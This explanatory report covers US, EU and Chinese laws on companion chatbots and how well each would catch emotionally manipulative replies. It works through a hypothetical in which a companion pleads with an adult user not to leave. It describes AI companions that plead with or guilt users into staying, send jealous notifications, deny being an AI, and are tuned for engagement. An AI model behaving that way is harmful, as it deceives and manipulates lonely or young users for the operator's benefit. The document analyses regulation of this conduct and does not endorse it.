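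The case for requiring such notices would be strong if people in the fourth group left more easily and were no lonelier. If they stayed just as long, regulators would have better reason to restrict the behaviour than to require more on-screen text.

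## What does the law require of companion chatbots?

As of December 2026, American laws on companion chatbots mostly require labels and a plan for users in crisis. From January 2027, newer state laws will restrict emotional pressure, but they mainly protect children. The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation of people of any age, but only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An adult whose companion pleads with them to stay therefore depends largely on general consumer law, which was not written for chatbots.

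| Law | In force from | Whom its rules on manipulation protect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Everyone |
| New York, Article 47 | 5 November 2025 | It has none, only notices and crisis plans |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | It has none, only notices and crisis plans |
| China's rules on humanlike AI | 15 July 2026 | Everyone, with extra rules for minors |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | It has none, only notices |
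| Washington HB 2225 and Oregon SB 1546 | 1 January 2027 | Minors |
| New York, Article 48 | 1 January 2027 | Minors, and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked |
| California SB 1119 | 1 July 2027 for most duties | Minors, and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked |

### Telling users that the companion is a machine

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. Similarly, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a company to tell adults that a chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake it for a human. An app that openly sells AI girlfriends may therefore not have to tell most of its adult users under either law.

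The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires, in all cases, a notice that the user is not talking to a human. It must appear when an interaction begins, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Washington will require a notice every three hours for adults and every hour for minors, according to the law firm Hunton (2026). Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains that Washington operators must also prevent their chatbots from claiming to be human. A commercial version of Day, the research chatbot that denied being an AI, would break that rule.

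Such reminders may do little for people who chose an AI companion, and companies don't have to say in any of these notices what they want from the user. A Utah law that took effect in May 2025 goes slightly further, but only for chatbots that offer something like therapy. If one of these chatbots recommends a product, its supplier must label the advertisement and disclose any sponsorship.

### Banning emotional pressure

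To prove a breach of the ban on manipulation in Article 5 of the AI Act, a regulator has to establish four conditions. The system must use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. These must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

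A regulator doesn't have to show that the company meant to harm anyone. But the word "purposefully" could still be an obstacle, since a model may plead with users only because lovers in its training text do. A company that found the pleading in its tests and kept it would have more trouble arguing that it wasn't purposeful. Article 5 separately bans exploiting a person's vulnerability, but only if it comes from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't on the list, although many lonely people are also old, disabled or poor.

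American states instead list the behaviour they don't want. Washington bars techniques that draw a minor into an emotional relationship or prolong one. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips (2026), these include prompting the minor to return for emotional support, praising them excessively and imitating a romance. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, also lists simulated distress.

New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, has a longer list. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) contains the text. California's SB 1119, or Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) has the full text of the California measure.

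| Behaviour towards a minor | New York, Article 48 | California SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming human emotions | Banned | Banned |
| Pleading with the user to stay | Banned as an "emotional appeal" | Banned if it discourages breaks |
| Romance | Banned as a claimed personal relationship | Banned |
| Flattery | Banned | Banned if excessive for the context |
| Asking for money to keep the relationship going | Not listed by name | Banned |
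| Using personal details from earlier chats | Banned after 12 hours, or in a new session | Off by default, but a parent can allow it |

New York prohibits companies from providing any feature that generates these outputs. California requires only that they take "reasonable measures" to prevent them. California's standard is easier to meet because a model's outputs are partly random, so it will occasionally break any rule.

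The limits on memory could lead to more complaints about gaslighting, because companions that forget are a common source of such complaints and both states will make companions forget more. However, both states also stop a companion from presenting itself as human to a minor, so it could then say that the software has no record of an earlier conversation.

Neither New York nor California bans training chatbots for engagement in itself. New York's law covers outputs that "optimize user engagement" only when this overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails, so a reward model like Chai's could remain legal. California defines a dark pattern by its effect on the user's autonomy, regardless of intent, but bans dark patterns only in the design of safety features and controls. That ban would cover a hidden parental control but not a manipulative goodbye, which other parts of the law might cover.

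### Protecting children and people in crisis

California and New York both require companion chatbot companies to have a plan for responding to users of any age who express suicidal thoughts. To offer a companion in New York, a company must make reasonable efforts to detect such messages and must refer the user to a crisis service, according to the New York State Senate's *§ 1701. Prohibitions and requirements* (2025). California's SB 243 also requires companies to publish their plan and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

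SB 1119 adds many more requirements for children's use of companions. Unless a parent changes the settings, a companion can't send a child notifications, and the child can use it for no more than one hour per session or two hours a day. The default ban on notifications would block jealous notifications like those Participant 16 received from her Character.AI companion.

When a chatbot detects a child's threat of self-harm, California law lets the company either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. Once the company knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable. Some reports suggest a broader duty to alert parents. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, writes that companies will have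 to do so when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

California also appears to have a gap between its old and new laws. SB 243 requires companies to remind known minors every three hours to take a break, and to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. SB 1119 deletes those duties without setting a later date for doing so, so they probably end on 1 January 2027, when most of the year's new California laws take effect. The duties that replace them start six months later.

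The first independent audits, which could reveal what happens inside a company, are due by 2029, but companies with revenue below $500 million a year are exempt until 2032. Character.AI's revenue was running at about $64 million a year in August 2026, so OpenAI and Meta will face audits long before most companies whose main product is companionship.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the federal GUARD Act in October 2025. Their original bill would ban AI companions for minors and require a chatbot to remind all users every 30 minutes that it isn't human. The act doesn't appear to have become law.

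### Changing or closing a companion

The American companion laws don't require a company to tell users that it has altered their companion or plans to shut it down. In California, a substantial change will trigger a new assessment of the risks to children, but users may never hear about it.

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft of its rules that required providers to handle the removal of a feature properly, for example by giving advance notice or making a public statement. Even the short warnings that Doubao and Qwen gave their users would satisfy that wording.

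Since 2022, an EU directive on digital content, which is not specific to AI, has given consumers stronger rights when a company changes a digital service. If the change goes beyond what is needed to keep the service working, the company must have a valid reason in the contract and inform the consumer clearly. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the consumer can usually cancel within 30 days at no cost. These rules also apply to many free services that collect personal data. The directive would have given European Replika subscribers good grounds to object when Luka removed erotic role-play. A company can avoid cancellations by letting people keep the unmodified version, as Luka eventually did for established users.

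A new owner may also drop protections that the old one adopted voluntarily. Forty attorneys general made this point about Character.AI's limits on minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The new state laws will require some of those limits, whoever owns the app.

### What general consumer law can reach

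The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices in almost any industry. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under FTC policy since 1980, a small harm to many people can count as substantial, but emotional harm alone ordinarily can't.

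States have similar laws and have begun to use them. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. The states that investigated Character.AI after a teenager's death have identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations but haven't proved any in court.

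In September 2025, as part of an inquiry into companion chatbots, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they make money from engagement, develop characters and protect children. Replika's owner, Luka, was not among them, despite the advocacy groups' earlier complaint about it. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published any findings or brought a case as a result. The subpoenas described in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) are part of a different investigation.

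Italy's Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025 under data protection law. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) connects the fine with weak age checks. The Garante also found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data and had explained that use poorly. It didn't have to decide whether Replika manipulated anyone. Missing age checks and a poor privacy notice are much easier to prove than manipulation, which may be why the clearest penalty against a companion company was for those failings.

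Europe also has a general law on unfair commercial practices, which bans undue influence that is likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise take. The European Commission's guidance counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. The Commission has also been preparing the Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns and addictive design.

### An adult says goodbye

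Suppose Sam, who is 34, tells Iris he is going to bed, and she replies, "I exist solely for you, remember?" He stays another minute, then leaves. He always knew that Iris is an AI. The table applies each rule as if it were already in force where he lives.

| Rule | Would it catch the reply? | What someone would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| AI notices (EU, California, New York) | No | That the company had left out a required notice |
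| New York, Article 48 | Yes, if the company hadn't checked Sam's age | That a feature of Iris generates emotional appeals or claims a relationship |
| California SB 1119 | Possibly, if the company hadn't checked his age | That the reply discourages breaks and the company lacked reasonable measures to prevent it |
| Washington HB 2225 | No, because Sam is an adult | Not applicable |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Probably not | A purposeful technique, a distorted decision and significant harm |
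| EU law on unfair practices | Possibly | Undue influence that would probably change an average consumer's decision |
| FTC, deception | Probably not | That reasonable users would believe the line and act on it |
| FTC, unfairness | Probably not | Substantial injury that Sam couldn't reasonably avoid |
| China's draft rules | Probably | That Sam asked to leave and the service obstructed him |

A case against the company would face the fewest obstacles under New York's law. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation, but she wouldn't have to show that the company intended anything, that Sam stayed longer or that he suffered. The law also covers "prompted" appeals, so the company couldn't defend itself by saying that Sam had asked for a clingy girlfriend. But if the company had used an approved method to confirm that Sam was an adult, the law would allow the reply, however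 manipulative.

California's law also protects every user if a company doesn't determine users' ages. But it offers Sam very little, because civil penalties are calculated per affected child, and only a child, or a parent acting for one, can sue for damages. SB 243 does let adults sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but Iris's reply wouldn't violate it.

The line is false, which supports the deception claim. Iris is a commercial product, and the same model may be talking to thousands of other people. But the company would argue that a reasonable adult takes the line as part of a romance, not as a statement of fact. The best answer would be evidence that many users do believe such lines, or that the company knew the line changed users' behavior.

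Proving harm is the biggest obstacle in the other American and European cases. In De Freitas's experiment, a reply of this type kept people about 26 seconds longer than an ordinary goodbye. A court is unlikely to call that a significant harm or a substantial injury. A lawyer would need to show a pattern, such as months of lost sleep after hundreds of similar replies, and rule out other explanations for it.

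The case becomes much stronger if Iris adds that Sam must buy the yearly subscription or she will be all alone. If he buys it, he has lost money, which courts can measure, and the false claim directly concerns what he is buying. The company's records could settle most of the remaining questions. If the company compared two versions of Iris and kept the one that pleaded because more people renewed, records of that decision would be good evidence of both purpose and effect. Sam can't see those records, but a regulator can demand them.

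The Chinese draft avoids most of these difficulties by focusing on how users leave. It required companion services to offer an easy way out, not to obstruct users who want to leave, and to stop promptly when a user asks to end the conversation by button or keyword. If the final rules are applied in the same way, a regulator could compare a user's goodbye with the chatbot's next message and wouldn't need to ask how Sam felt. A company could still argue that one sentence doesn't obstruct anyone who can close the app.

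### Objections to these rules

Companies complain most about how many products the laws cover. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that Washington's definition could include ordinary business chatbots as they become more conversational. In California, a cable industry group objected to the definition in SB 243 and preferred the one in New York's first companion law, according to a California State Assembly analysis of another bill. New York has since widened its definition for the rules on minors, which now cover almost any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies. The wider definition is probably bad for the industry but sensible, because many people form relationships with general assistants.

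The industry has supported some regulation. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed an early version of the bill unless lawmakers amended it, but also called it "an important step in the right direction". OpenAI supported the law. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), because he thought it could amount to a ban on companions for minors.

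Another complaint is that the new rules are vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told Levy that New York's law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". She has a point. The law bans chatbots from giving minors "personal opinions", so a homework assistant that called a poem beautiful might break it. The law also bans flattery without setting a threshold.

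That breadth also makes the law vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. American courts are usually suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content, and a ban on opinions and emotional appeals does so explicitly. A presidential order in December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws on First Amendment and interstate commerce grounds, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins. States can reply that the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, and that a companion chatbot's emotional appeals are part of how the product works. The courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech.

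Adult users object to losing an affectionate companion they chose. To keep one in New York, an adult will have to go through an age check, and stating an age won't be enough. The law requires companies to offer at least one method that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and to delete the information afterwards, with narrow legal exceptions. This reduces the privacy risk, but some people will still be reluctant to prove their age to an app they have told about their sex life or their depression. Others may find that a company has made everyone's companion less affectionate because that costs less than checking ages.

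A rule limited to goodbyes would avoid many of these objections. It could require a companion chatbot to accept a user's clear request to leave, unless an adult had switched on a possessive character in the settings. It would not restrict opinions, romance or compliments. Companies could still argue that it restricts speech, but it would restrict far less than New York's list does. It would also protect adults who have passed an age check, whom New York's and California's new rules do not cover.
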